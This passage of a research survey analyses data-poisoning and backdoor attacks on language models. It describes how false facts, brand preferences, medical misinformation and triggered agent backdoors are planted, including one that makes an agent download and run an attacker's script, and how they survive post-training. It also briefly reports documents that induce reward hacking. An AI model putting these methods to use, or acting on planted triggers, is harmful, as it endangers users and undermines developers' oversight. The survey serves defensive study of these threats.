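Real models also draw on related text, but the proportion of false statements seems to matter. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2025) continued pretraining Qwen2.5 models on a corpus made up entirely of true and false statements about 52 facts. When 10% of the statements were false, the models gave the false answer 5–9% of the time. When 50% were false, they gave it 27–33% of the time, and when 90% or more were false, they gave it over 55% of the time. Many of the remaining answers matched neither the true answer nor the false one.

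Answers about common facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones, although the original pretraining data presumably contained more evidence for them. Perhaps clean data protects an answer mainly when it comes alongside or after the poison. Extra clean training before the poison also made no difference in Souly and colleagues' backdoor experiments.

Training might also favour the truth when both versions are equally common, at least if the errors are random. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this with small models trained from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each given once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights put 59% of the probability on the correct solution, against the 50% expected from frequency alone. When every wrong solution to a type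 of problem contained the same systematic error, the figure was 49%. Training somewhat favoured the truth over another systematic error, so consistency doesn't always protect a falsehood. But poisoners usually repeat one consistent claim, and in these tests training mostly failed to filter out errors of that kind.

### The Lethal Dose Conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, conjectured a general limit on how much poison a learner can withstand. Suppose the most efficient possible learner needs n clean examples to get a particular input right reliably. Then no learner trained on N examples can stay accurate on that input if an attacker may change more than about N/n of them, up to a constant factor. The intuition is that once one example in n is poisoned, any sample large enough to learn from will probably contain poison.

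Suppose there are 1,000 unrelated facts, and each training example states one of them at random. A learner has to see a fact to know it. After 1,000 examples, it has a 63% chance of having seen any particular fact, so n is roughly 1,000. A training set of 100,000 examples states each fact about 100 times, which matches N/n. To change one answer, the attacker has to tamper with about as many examples as there are true statements of that fact. Doubling the training set doubles the dose, so the poison rate stays at one in a thousand. With the original 100,000 examples, a fact that comes up a tenth as often has an n of about 10,000 and a dose of about 10.

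Shan and colleagues found this pattern with Nightshade, where the amount of poison needed grew in proportion to the number of clean pictures of a concept. The pattern also implies that obscure questions need the least poison. An input that resembles a lot of other data is easy to learn, so its n is small and its dose is large. That would explain why the CIFAR-10 planes that clean networks recognised most reliably were the hardest to poison.

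Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for this memorisation task and two other simplified tasks, not for language models. Their attacker is stronger than a web author because it knows how the clean data is distributed and can delete examples as well as add them. The dose is an upper limit on the poison that the best possible learner can tolerate, so ordinary training may fail with far less.

Deep partition aggregation is a defence that gets near the ceiling in theory. The developer splits the data into parts, trains a model on each and takes a majority vote, so each added example can change only one vote. This is hard to do with a foundation model, because every part would have to be large enough to train a good model.

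The conjecture predicts little about triggers, because it concerns the answer that clean data supports for a given input, and a prompt with a rare trigger almost never appears in clean data. If a learner had to memorise the right response to that exact prompt, n would be very large and a handful of poisons would be enough. If it could infer from other text that the trigger is meaningless, n would be small and it could in principle tolerate a lot of poison. The near-constant number of poisons that Souly and colleagues found doesn't contradict the conjecture, because they tested ordinary training and the conjecture is about the best possible learner.

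In *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a theory of attacks that do use a trigger. For a single artificial neuron, they worked out how strong the trigger must be if the attacker poisons a share π of one class. If the neuron can't learn new features, the required strength scales as π^(−1/2). If it can, the strength scales only as π^(−1/4), so cutting the poison to a hundredth requires a trigger about three times as strong, rather than ten times. Small image classifiers showed the same difference. An attacker with a trigger can therefore make up for scarce poison by making the trigger more conspicuous, but an attacker without one can't, because the user writes the question.

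### Which car is more comfortable?

Graf and colleagues first estimated how many planted comments would end up in a corpus, then trained models to see what effect such comments would have. They wrote short exchanges that favour Citroën over Renault, Boeing over Airbus or Pfizer over Moderna, using pairs from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues. For each pair, they used 40 exchanges as poison and kept 20 others for testing. The poison made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the pretraining tokens. They trained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion weights, on about 40 tokens per weight.

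The test compares two versions of the same answer with the company names swapped. The score is how often the model assigns a higher probability to the version that favours the attacker's company, so 50% means no preference. The table gives the largest model's scores, in percent, averaged over the three pairs.

| Poison rate | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5 | 51.3 |
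| 0.001% | 63.7 | 53.6 |
| 0.01% | 71.2 | 54.6 |
| 0.1% | 71.5 | 54.0 |

At the highest rate, the poison raised the preference by 19 points before tuning and 2.6 points after. With only 60 test exchanges, a rise of two or three points could be due to chance, and the rise didn't grow steadily with the poison rate. The smallest model kept more of the effect, 7.4 of 18.6 points.

In these runs, the poison looked like a transcript of a user talking to an assistant, which a filter could easily catch. Graf and colleagues also tried plain prose without speaker labels. At the 0.1% rate, the prose raised the largest model's preference by 18.2 points before tuning but had no measurable effect afterward (−0.3 points). The missing labels can't fully explain this loss, because in the smallest model the prose kept a 9-point effect after tuning, more than the transcript did. The scores before tuning may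 somewhat overstate the attack's effect, since the test used the same format as each model's poison.

The results before tuning don't fit the idea that clean data dilutes triggerless poison. Each pair of runs in the next table compares two models of very different sizes that saw nearly the same number of poisoned tokens, as estimated from the poison rates and approximate training-set sizes.

| Model | Poison rate | Poisoned tokens | Rise in preference (points) |
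|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million weights | 0.01% | about 260,000 | 9.5 |
| 709 million weights | 0.001% | about 280,000 | 11.1 |
| 65 million weights | 0.1% | about 2.6 million | 18.6 |
| 709 million weights | 0.01% | about 2.8 million | 17.6 |

The larger model was trained on about eleven times as much clean text, yet its preference shifted by about the same amount. Larger models may learn more from each exchange, which would hide the dilution. Very little of the clean text may also contradict the poison. Clean models of every size scored between 52% and 56%, so training on web text had left them with almost no preference to overturn. The c in the formula counts only pages that answer the same question, and few pages compare a Citroën's comfort with a Renault's.

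Models seem to need more documents to learn claims that conflict with what they already know. *Believe It or Not* (2025) reports that teaching a model one false fact by fine-tuning typically takes 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, and that the least plausible facts benefit from more. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found that adding documents had diminishing returns. When researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts, its belief rate was 8% with one document per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. The two studies test belief differently, so their numbers aren't directly comparable, but neither suggests that a few hundred documents will reliably replace a fact.

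### Medical misinformation

Medicine should be better protected than car brands, because web corpora contain a lot of correct medical text. In the best-known test, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical claims in a popular training dataset, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from a US health agency. Clinicians judged the text from the study's models, which predate 2025, in a blinded review.

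According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful completions rose by 4.8% when misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data. Scores on standard language benchmarks didn't change, so a developer who relied on them would have missed the rise. NYU Langone, the medical centre behind the research, describes the result as a significantly greater risk of medical harm. That is strong wording for a 4.8% rise, though even a small rise could hurt many people if a model is widely used.

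Other figures from the study look larger because they count all bad answers, including some that would have been bad without any poison. Kowatek's *It's remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, which reproduces a news report, says that over 10% of answers contained wrong information with vaccine misinformation at 0.01%, and over 7% were harmful at 0.001%.

The team also estimated that attacking a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles and cost under $100. This assumes that the poison rate has to stay the same as the corpus grows, since 40,000 articles of 500 tokens each make up 0.001% of 2 trillion tokens. If the attack instead needed a fixed number of poisoned documents, as backdoors did, a larger corpus wouldn't raise the cost.

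As a defence, Alber and colleagues checked the models' answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established medical relationships. The check caught 91.9% of the harmful answers, and 81.3% of the answers it flagged were harmful. This works because medicine has an agreed body of facts, which questions of taste or politics mostly lack.

### A volunteer campaign on Wikipedia

Brazilek, Navas and Gnauck (2026), in *Small edits, large models*, studied 125 edits that a group called the Pro-Animal Wikipedians had made to 115 Wikipedia articles. The edits added sourced material on animal welfare to pages about food companies, politicians and similar subjects. They are factual and follow Wikipedia's rules, so this is open advocacy, but they would reach a model by the same route as poisoned text.

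They measured influence in three ways:

1. They compared the gradients that passages and questions produce in Llama 3.1 8B, much as gradient matching does. They used 36 of the group's passages and 36 other passages from the same articles. For questions about animal welfare, the group's passages took 68% of the top five places, against 50% expected by chance. For other questions about the same companies and people, they took 52%.
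2. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B on 118 of the group's passages and 118 random Wikipedia passages, then traced the training backwards to estimate how much each passage had helped with each question. In all five runs, the ten most influential passages for animal-welfare questions came from the group. For the other questions, four to six of the ten did.
3. They fine-tuned one copy of the 1B model on the group's passages and another on the random ones. The first had a perplexity of 8.4 on the animal-welfare text and the second 12.4, compared with 11.9 for the original model.

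These effects on how well a model predicts text are large and consistent, but Brazilek and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure what a chatbot would say. The paper's claim that the edits shape "LLM values" therefore goes beyond its evidence. The abstract also calls the third test's text held-out, whereas the methods describe testing each model on the same passages it or its counterpart had trained on, which makes this test weaker than it looks.

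None of the comparisons used animal-welfare text by other writers. The results therefore show that text about animal welfare helps a model predict other text on the subject, which would probably be true whoever wrote it.

Brazilek and colleagues argue that the effect would be only two to five times weaker in a frontier model. They compare a corpus of 15 trillion tokens with the roughly 1 trillion they assume the 1B model was pretrained on, and allow for the extra weight developers give Wikipedia. But they measured the effects by fine-tuning on 236 passages, half of them the group's own, so the dilution in a real corpus would be far greater. They also point out that news reports and campaign groups repeat the same facts elsewhere on the web. That would strengthen the association, but a model could then learn it without the edits.

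### One answer or a whole topic

Even when an attacker wants just one wrong answer to one factual question, it's not obvious when to call the attack a success.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained eight models on 1,000 false statements per country, such as that Berlin is the capital of France, and compared them with copies trained on true statements. In a direct choice between the true and false capitals, the poisoned models preferred the false one 95.8% to 100% of the time. The researchers then had a simple program pick each country's capital from eight cities, using only a model's answers to seven yes-or-no questions. The program picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often when it used the poisoned models' answers than when it used those of the copies trained on true statements.

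In this game, the program's accuracy with Gemma-2-9B fell by 26 points, but picks of the false capital rose by only 10, so many of the new errors were cities the attacker hadn't chosen. In another experiment, further training on the true statements restored the direct answers almost completely, yet the program still did no better than chance. A developer who checked only the direct answers would have wrongly concluded that the model was repaired.

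Tian and Rizoiu also tested a real rumour. Facebook posts had claimed that police made more than 180 arrests for arson during Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. In fact police had taken legal action of some kind against 183 people and charged 24 over fires they were suspected of lighting deliberately. A Qwen3.5 model trained on the posts asserted in 15 of 36 summaries, opinions and briefings that there had been arson arrests, compared with 3 of 36 after training on corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Only 7 of the 15 answers gave the number 183, so the other 8 would count as failures if judged by the exact claim, as an image attack would be. But all 15 would satisfy someone who wanted people to blame arsonists.

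Propagandists usually want to shift a whole topic in this way, and the shift may be too small to show in any one answer. Measuring it takes many questions and a comparison model that didn't train on the material. Outsiders can't get such a comparison for commercial models, so they must look for indirect signs. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combined pretraining experiments with audits of commercial systems. In the audits, the systems answered more positively about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The paper also found, across countries, a stronger pro-government slant in the languages of places with less media freedom. This is only a correlation, but we would expect it if clean evidence protects answers and some languages have less of it. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media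 made up as much as 17.8% of the web text in one language, Uyghur.

The Lethal Dose Conjecture is less useful when the target is a whole topic, because it gives a dose for one input at a time. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) warns that treating these doses as independent can overestimate how well an attack works on many inputs at once, since the same poison may not work on all of them. An attacker targeting unrelated facts would need separate poison for each. The bushfire posts affected many different requests because one story was relevant to all of them. An attacker with a broad goal can also make progress by changing answers to obscure questions, even if the attack fails on well-documented ones.

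## Does poison from pretraining survive later training?

When Graf and colleagues instruction-tuned their largest model on clean data, most of the planted brand preference disappeared. Image poisons often failed similarly when the victim's training differed from the setup the attacker had tested. Poison in web text must also survive a change in training, because post-training always follows pretraining. Souly and colleagues showed that 250 documents can plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish, and that further clean pretraining slowly weakens a backdoor. But they didn't test whether poison from pretraining survives post-training, and they called the earlier evidence inconclusive.

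### Four goals, one clean pipeline

Much of that earlier evidence comes from Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens. They then trained each model to be helpful and harmless, using clean instruction tuning and direct preference training. The models follow the design of OLMo, an open model from 2024, but were pretrained on only about 5% of its training data, so they are weak by current standards.

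Poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining tokens and was written as chats between a user and an assistant. An outsider can't know how a developer will mark the turns of a conversation, so Zhang and colleagues copied the formats of five public models. None matched the format they later used for post-training. They tested four attack goals separately.

| Goal | Trigger | Measure | Result after clean post-training |
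|---|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Share of responses with a perplexity over 100 under another model | Up to 100% |
| Repeat the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Share of the prompt leaked, best of ten attempts | In the larger models, more than a hand-written extraction attack got from clean models |
| Answer harmful requests | Yes | Share of unsafe responses | No higher than in clean models |
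| Prefer one product, or a false answer to a factual comparison | No | How often the model gives the attacker's answer the higher probability | Higher than in clean models |

Zhang and colleagues call an attack persistent if it has any measurable effect after post-training, which is a lenient standard. The gibberish backdoor easily met it, and the backdoored models behaved normally without the trigger. The backdoor worked about as well at a poison rate of 0.01% and still clearly worked at 0.001%, or a million tokens.

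Safety training doesn't explain why the attack on refusals failed, because the poisoned models couldn't reliably write a coherent answer to a harmful request even before that training. The trigger did change their behaviour, often by making them produce garbled text. A more capable model might learn the intended behaviour from the same poison, so this result doesn't show that post-training removes such backdoors.

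### A backdoor in an agent

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* tests a more dangerous behaviour. The poisoned model becomes an agent that runs commands on a computer, and the trigger makes it issue a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. The attacker can change that script at any time without modifying the model again.

The team pretrained Qwen3-style models with 0.6, 1.7 or 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison. All later training was clean. The team first instruction-tuned the models on about 150,000 examples, nearly half of them about using a terminal or writing code. It then trained them on 9,369 preference pairs about safety, and finally used reinforcement learning on 200 terminal tasks with checkable results.

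One of the two triggers was a rare string, which the attacker has to plant somewhere the agent will read it, such as a web page. The other was any file path containing a certain company's name. Such paths occur naturally on that company's machines, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the input, as they normally would with a backdoor.

The team also wrote the poison in two forms, demonstrations and declarations. Demonstrations were transcripts in which an assistant sees the trigger and responds with the command. Declarations were varied technical documents that state the link between trigger and command as fact. The team tested the finished agents on about 1,000 new requests, with 32 attempts at each. The table shows success rates in percent for declarations, averaged over three training runs.

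| Weights | Ordinary trigger, at least one of 32 attempts | Ordinary trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least one of 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Results varied a lot between runs. With the ordinary trigger, the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 24% to 84% on the 32-attempt measure. With the rare trigger, the largest models ranged from 4% to 20%.

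Clean training did little to remove the backdoor. In the largest model with the ordinary trigger, the 32-attempt rate rose from 30.2% to 92.0% during instruction tuning, because the model learned the conversation format used in the test. The rate was 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. With the rare trigger, reinforcement learning lowered the rate from 13.8% to 10.5%.

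A developer would have had little chance of noticing the poison. On general benchmarks, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% and the clean one 58.3%. Clean models never issued the attacker's command, and poisoned models issued it in at most 0.06% of attempts when the team removed the rare trigger from the test requests.

The team reports the 32-attempt rate because a deployed agent may meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. That is reasonable, but the successes must cluster on certain requests. If every request were equally vulnerable, a single-attempt rate of 1.8% would produce at least one success on over a third of requests, rather than the reported 10.5%. Repeating a request that has already failed many times therefore gains the attacker little.

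The gap between the two triggers is also hard to interpret, because the team tested them on different requests. The ordinary trigger came in requests to set up a system. The paper's example asks the agent to use a remote setup script, so a model that has learned the attacker's address only has to fill it in. The rare trigger came with unrelated chores such as listing files, and the team excluded chores that involved downloading or installing anything. The team doesn't report testing the setup requests with file paths that lack the company's name, so it's unclear how much of the 92.7% depends on the trigger. The attack did work as well on paths that weren't in the poison as on paths that were.

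### How much poison the agent backdoor needs

At a rate of 0.1%, the corpus contained roughly half a million poisoned documents. To test whether fewer would work, the team trained the largest model on smaller amounts of poison with the rare trigger, with one run per amount. The 32-attempt rate was 20.0% with the full amount, 0.8% with 50,000 poisoned documents and 1.4% with 2,500. The rise from 0.8% to 1.4% is probably noise. With 2,500 documents, the command appeared in only 0.07% of single attempts, though it never appeared without the trigger.

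In five other runs, with various model sizes and triggers, 250 documents had no effect. These documents are much shorter than the ones Souly and colleagues used, but length can't explain the whole difference. The 2,500 documents contain about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish. Teaching a model an exact command evidently takes far more poison than making it produce gibberish, at least when the model learns the command from prose and is tested after three more rounds of training.

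One exception to the pattern is a 1.7-billion-parameter model, which reached 20.8% with the rare trigger after training on 50,000 poisoned documents in a corpus of 40 billion tokens. The 4-billion-parameter model reached 0.8% with the same number of poisoned documents in 100 billion tokens. The smaller model was more vulnerable, perhaps by chance or because it saw less clean text. Each figure comes from one run, so we can't rule out either the poison count or the poison rate as the quantity that matters for this attack.

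### Do larger models keep more of the poison?

In the main experiments, the agent backdoor grew much stronger with model size. But in tests by Graf and colleagues, the two largest models kept the smallest share of their brand preference after instruction tuning. Before tuning, the preference was about equally strong at every size, at least at the higher poison rates.

The model sizes in these two studies barely overlap. Graf and colleagues stopped at 1.3 billion weights, and the agent experiments began at 0.6 billion. Zhang and colleagues covered the gap by testing the same kind of product comparisons on models with up to 7 billion weights. The preferences they planted survived both instruction tuning and preference training, with no clear trend by model size. They spread the poison over at least 50 comparisons, so each one got a much smaller share than in the tests by Graf and colleagues.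 Too little poison therefore can't explain why the preference faded for Graf and colleagues but lasted for Zhang and colleagues.

Effects that need no trigger can also survive later training in a fairly large model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 500 billion tokens of web text plus invented documents about how AI systems behave, which made up about 1% of the data. They then tested the models on thousands of scenarios that offered a safe and an unsafe action. After instruction tuning and preference training, a model trained on documents about well-behaved AI chose the unsafe action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for a model trained without the added documents. These documents were meant to make the model safer, but an attacker's documents would enter the training data the same way. The added documents' share of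 the data was, however, ten times the poison rate used in the other studies.

Other evidence on size is mixed too. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024) poisoned fine-tuning data in models that are now old. It found that larger models were more susceptible on average, but probably less susceptible in the Gemma 2 family. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, only prompt leaking clearly became easier in larger models. Size probably doesn't affect every kind of poison in the same way.

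### What decides whether poison survives

Measuring success over 32 attempts doesn't create the upward trend with model size, because the single-attempt rates in the agent experiments rise just as clearly. But differences in skill could explain why some attacks strengthen with size. To leak a prompt, a model has to copy it accurately, and the agent has to write a working command. Larger models are better at such tasks, whatever the poison taught them. Writing gibberish takes no skill, and that attack showed no clear trend with size. Skill can't explain why the brand preference faded, because the preference tests only compare the probabilities of two given sentences.

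In the largest agent model, poison written as declarations succeeded 92.7% of the time on the 32-attempt measure with the ordinary trigger, while poison written as demonstrations succeeded 3.2% of the time. With the rare trigger, the rates were 10.5% and 0.0%. The team suggests that a demonstration teaches a habit of responding in a certain way, which clean conversations overwrite. A declaration teaches something closer to a belief, which the model can apply in any format and which later training does not target.

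Other experiments make this plausible. Hu, Wright and colleagues found in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* that documents that discuss cheating on tasks, without demonstrating it, can raise or lower how often a model cheats. *Believe It or Not* reports that invented documents work best when they state a false fact directly and agree with each other, and that realism matters much less. However, neither study put its documents into pretraining and then tracked their effects through a full post-training pipeline.

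Demonstrations aren't always weak, either. Zhang and colleagues used them for the gibberish backdoor, which worked on nearly every prompt after post-training. In the agent experiments, demonstrations hardly worked at any stage, so we can't tell whether clean training erased the behavior or it never carried over to the new conversation format. In Graf and colleagues' tests, text with simple question-and-answer labels left a preference of about two points in the largest model, while plain prose left none. Their prose was the same kind of exchange with the labels removed, rather than a stated rule about how a model should act, so this doesn't necessarily contradict the agent result.

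Whether a backdoor survives later training probably depends on what the later data teaches. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during instruction tuning that made models answer harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples was enough to make the backdoor work on more than 90% of triggered requests. Clean reinforcement learning on preferences for harmless answers then reduced that rate to nearly zero, and clean direct preference training did the same for models with less poison. The agent study used preference data from the same collection, but its backdoor hardly changed, probably because harmlessness data teaches models not to answer harmful requests but has little to do with terminal commands.

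Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, offer a way to make this idea precise. Let L be a model's loss on the backdoor, which is low when the trigger reliably produces the attacker's behaviour. After one small step of clean training with step size η, approximately

L(after) = L(before) − η · (g_backdoor · g_clean).

Here g_backdoor is the gradient of the backdoor loss and g_clean is the gradient of the loss on clean data. Clean training strengthens the backdoor if the two gradients point in similar directions, weakens it if they point in opposing directions, and does not affect it if they are perpendicular. Gradient matching for images relies on a similar product of gradients.

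The formula also shows that a backdoor's starting strength matters. Zhan and colleagues studied an attacker who supplies an already poisoned coding model, which a developer then trains further. Clean instruction tuning cut the success rate of triggered attempts from 100% to 8%, 20% and 7% in models of 3, 7 and 30 billion weights, and reinforcement learning then changed it by at most one percentage point. When they varied the initial strength while holding the gradients' alignment roughly fixed, the success rate after tuning ranged from 23% to 95%. The formula describes a single training step, so it can't predict the outcome of a whole training run. In both this study and the agent study, reinforcement learning on tasks left the remaining backdoor mostly intact.

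The results of Tice and colleagues partly fit this account. Safety training and documents about well-behaved AI push a model in roughly the same direction, and the documents' effect lasted. Documents about misbehaving AI raised unsafe choices from 45% to 51% before post-training, but after post-training that model did better than the one without added documents. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour makes it easier for later training to target. They also report that adding such documents in some other ways caused lasting harm, so later training in the opposite direction doesn't always undo the effect.

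The fading brand preference is harder to explain this way, because instruction data presumably contains few comparisons of Citroën and Renault. Perhaps models learn from that data to give balanced answers to such questions in general, and larger models learn this better. Nobody has tested this. A direct test would plant both a preference and a command in the same models, then put those models through the same post-training.

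All of these pipelines are also short compared with commercial ones, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor the agent team included midtraining. Tice and colleagues got most of their benefit from documents added only in the last 10% of training before post-training. Late data evidently has a large effect, so clean midtraining might weaken earlier poison, and poison in the midtraining data might be stronger.

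### Checking what the agent does

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* argues that developers should check an agent's actions before they run, since post-training may leave a backdoor in place. Filtering the corpus is difficult because declarations read like normal documentation. Deleting the trigger from the agent's input doesn't work when the trigger is an ordinary file path that the agent needs for its job. But with any trigger, the attack does no harm until the agent issues a command, so a developer can intervene at that point. The paper suggests running agents in isolated environments with few permissions, allowing only approved commands, asking a person to confirm risky ones, or having a classifier screen them.

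The team didn't test any of these measures, but there is a strong argument that they would work against this attack. The agent has to contact an unfamiliar server, so blocking that connection would stop the attack even if nobody knew the model was poisoned. A coding agent that slips a subtle flaw into otherwise useful code would be much harder to catch, though the team leaves open whether pretraining poison can teach a model to do this. Checking commands also wouldn't catch a chatbot that favours one company, because it only produces answers and there are no commands to check.

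An imperfect filter could be worth having alongside checks on the agent's commands, at least against a backdoor that needs as much poison as the team's rare-trigger one. In their runs with that trigger, cutting the poison by 90% reduced the 32-attempt success rate from 20.0% to 0.8%. This weakens their argument that a filter would have to catch nearly all the poison because so little is needed.

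## What changes when the attacker reaches instruction-tuning or preference data?

Poison in post-training data goes through much less later training than poison in a web page, and the datasets are far smaller. The closest parallel among image classifiers is adapting a pretrained network to a few thousand images, the setting where crafted poisons worked best. The attacker in that setting could not choose the labels, but someone who contributes instruction data often writes both the request and the response.

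### Who can contribute

Developers pay contractors to write example answers and to compare pairs of model responses. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies an attack by a dishonest contractor. In the public Anthropic dataset used in the paper, whoever wrote a prompt also ranked the two responses to it, and nobody checked the ranking.

Ordinary users also contribute preference data if a company trains on their ratings. A user can choose the prompt and vote on the response but can't write it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) got around this by prompting a model so that it sometimes produced a false statement, then upvoting the false responses.

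An attacker who writes a public instruction set has more control. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) points to Super-NaturalInstructions, a large collection of tasks to which anyone may submit. A developer still has to choose the poisoned set, but an attacker can make it attractive by including poisoned data that also raises benchmark scores, as *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes. In one test, training on preference data with 10% poison raised a Qwen model's helpfulness score by 18 percentage points.

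Finally, customers of fine-tuning services upload their own training data. Researchers tested only this route on a real commercial system, with Bowen, Murphy and colleagues sending poisoned datasets to OpenAI for *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*. It is also the least alarming route for everyone else, because the customer changes only their own copy of the model. Researchers simulated the other routes by editing datasets they already controlled. They measured what the poison does once it is in the data and assumed that it gets there.

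Reinforcement learning with checkable answers is harder for an attacker to reach than other parts of post-training. Sanderson and colleagues note that it uses no preference labels from outside, so there are none to corrupt. However, other researchers have poisoned it in a decentralised set-up, where untrusted computers generate the model's responses. An attacker could also try to corrupt the tasks or the programs that check the answers, since somebody has to supply them.

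### One phrase, many tasks

Wan and colleagues wanted a model to judge any text as positive if it contained a chosen trigger phrase, such as a famous name. An innocent user may well type that phrase, so the attacker doesn't have to tamper with the input.

They chose their examples by asking what would most affect a very simple classifier, one that adds up a weight for each word or phrase. If a text labelled "positive" contains the phrase x times and the classifier gives the text a total score s, the gradient for the phrase's weight is

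−x / (1 + eˢ).

Training therefore raises the weight most when the phrase occurs often and the rest of the text looks negative (a low s). So they took existing datasets, replaced names in them with the phrase, and ranked every text by

φ = count of the phrase − probability that the text is positive,

with both terms scaled to run from 0 to 1. A language model of the attacker's own supplied the probability. For wrongly labelled poison, the method picks very negative texts and marks them "positive". For clean-label poison, it picks texts that really are positive but that the model takes for negative, and the team removed any that turned out to be mislabelled.

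The attacked models were T5 models with 770 million to 11 billion weights, now long outdated, each instruction-tuned on about 5,000 examples from ten datasets, five of which contained poison. The success rate was the share of negative texts containing the phrase that were classified as positive, averaged over 13 tasks the model had never trained on. For the 3-billion model, 100 wrongly labelled examples (about 2% of the training data) gave a success rate of 92.8%. The same number of correctly labelled examples gave 55.6%, and 400 gave 77.6%. As with the hidden film title in Wallace and colleagues' earlier attack, disguising the poisoned examples made each one less effective but did not make the attack useless.

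The ranking formula affected the attack's strength less than how well it carried over to other kinds of task. Wrongly labelled poison chosen at random worked better than poison chosen by the formula on unfamiliar sentiment tasks (84% against 69%), but much worse on detecting toxic comments (38% against 71%).

A second attack tried to make the model fail at any task whenever the phrase appeared. The poisoned examples gave the phrase itself as the answer, but models trained on them rarely repeated it and mostly produced fragments about two characters long. The attack was much more effective when the poisoned examples were spread over many training tasks. With 756 examples concentrated in two tasks, inserting the phrase lowered scores on new tasks by 10.6 points, only slightly more than the 8.1-point drop for a clean model. With the same number spread over 36 tasks, the drop was between 43 and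 46 points. One contributor to a single dataset would struggle to spread examples across that many tasks.

### Promotion and refusal

An attacker may prefer a poisoned model that still does its job. In *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to make models advertise a fast-food brand or refuse harmless requests. Two of the team, Geiping and Goldstein, had worked on gradient matching for images, but the new method uses no gradients. The attacker adds an instruction to an ordinary request, for example to mention the brand, and sends both to GPT-3.5. The attacker then pairs the response with the original request alone to make a training example.

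The team called these poisons clean-label because each response is grammatical and makes sense as a reply to the request. This standard is looser than the one for images, because a request for dinner ideas has many acceptable answers where a picture of a bag has one correct label, and the attacker can choose whichever answer suits the attack. A refusal to explain how aeroplanes fly also meets this standard, although a careful reviewer would surely reject it.

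They fine-tuned OPT models with up to 6.7 billion weights on 52,000 examples, 1% to 10% of them poisoned, and tested the models on about 15,000 human-written requests. Brand mentions rose with the poison rate, and larger models were more susceptible. A cruder attack that inserted a fixed phrase into existing answers had less effect. Of several things they tried to promote, a made-up brand worked best, perhaps because the model had no earlier associations with it.

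A refusal counted as a success only if it gave a reason, as judged by GPT-3.5. By that measure, poisoning with varied refusals written by GPT-3.5 worked, while poisoning with a single stock refusal became less successful as the poison rate rose, because models learned to copy its wording, which gave no reason. Scores on standard knowledge tests hardly changed under either attack.

### How the design of the poison matters

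*PoisonForge* (Sun, Suri and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic test of such attacks, covering 12 open models with 2 to 32 billion weights. The attacker wants the model to use a certain word whenever it writes a particular kind of text, such as a poem. The request for that kind of text is the only trigger. The training set had 1,000 clean examples from other tasks and 10 poisoned ones, which GPT-4o wrote and a second model checked for naturalness. An attempt counted as a success if the word appeared anywhere in the output.

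On medium-length poems, the average success rate over all designs was 38.8%, but 11 of the 12 models exceeded 70% under the design that worked best on them. The word appeared in under 0.5% of outputs on unrelated tasks. The table shows how average success on poems varied with the design.

| Feature of the poison | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| One fixed word, mentioned once in each example | 26.0 |
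| One fixed word, mentioned five times | 57.7 |
| Any year from a list, mentioned five times | 77.9 |
| Any person's name from a list, mentioned five times | 12.7 |
| One fixed word, mentioned once, 100-word outputs | 33.7 |
| The same, 500-word outputs | 26.0 |
| The same, 1,000-word outputs | 11.4 |

The results with years show that models can learn a general rule from ten examples. The poison contained only seven different years, but the models used 39 on average. With names, the models mostly repeated the two or three in the poison.

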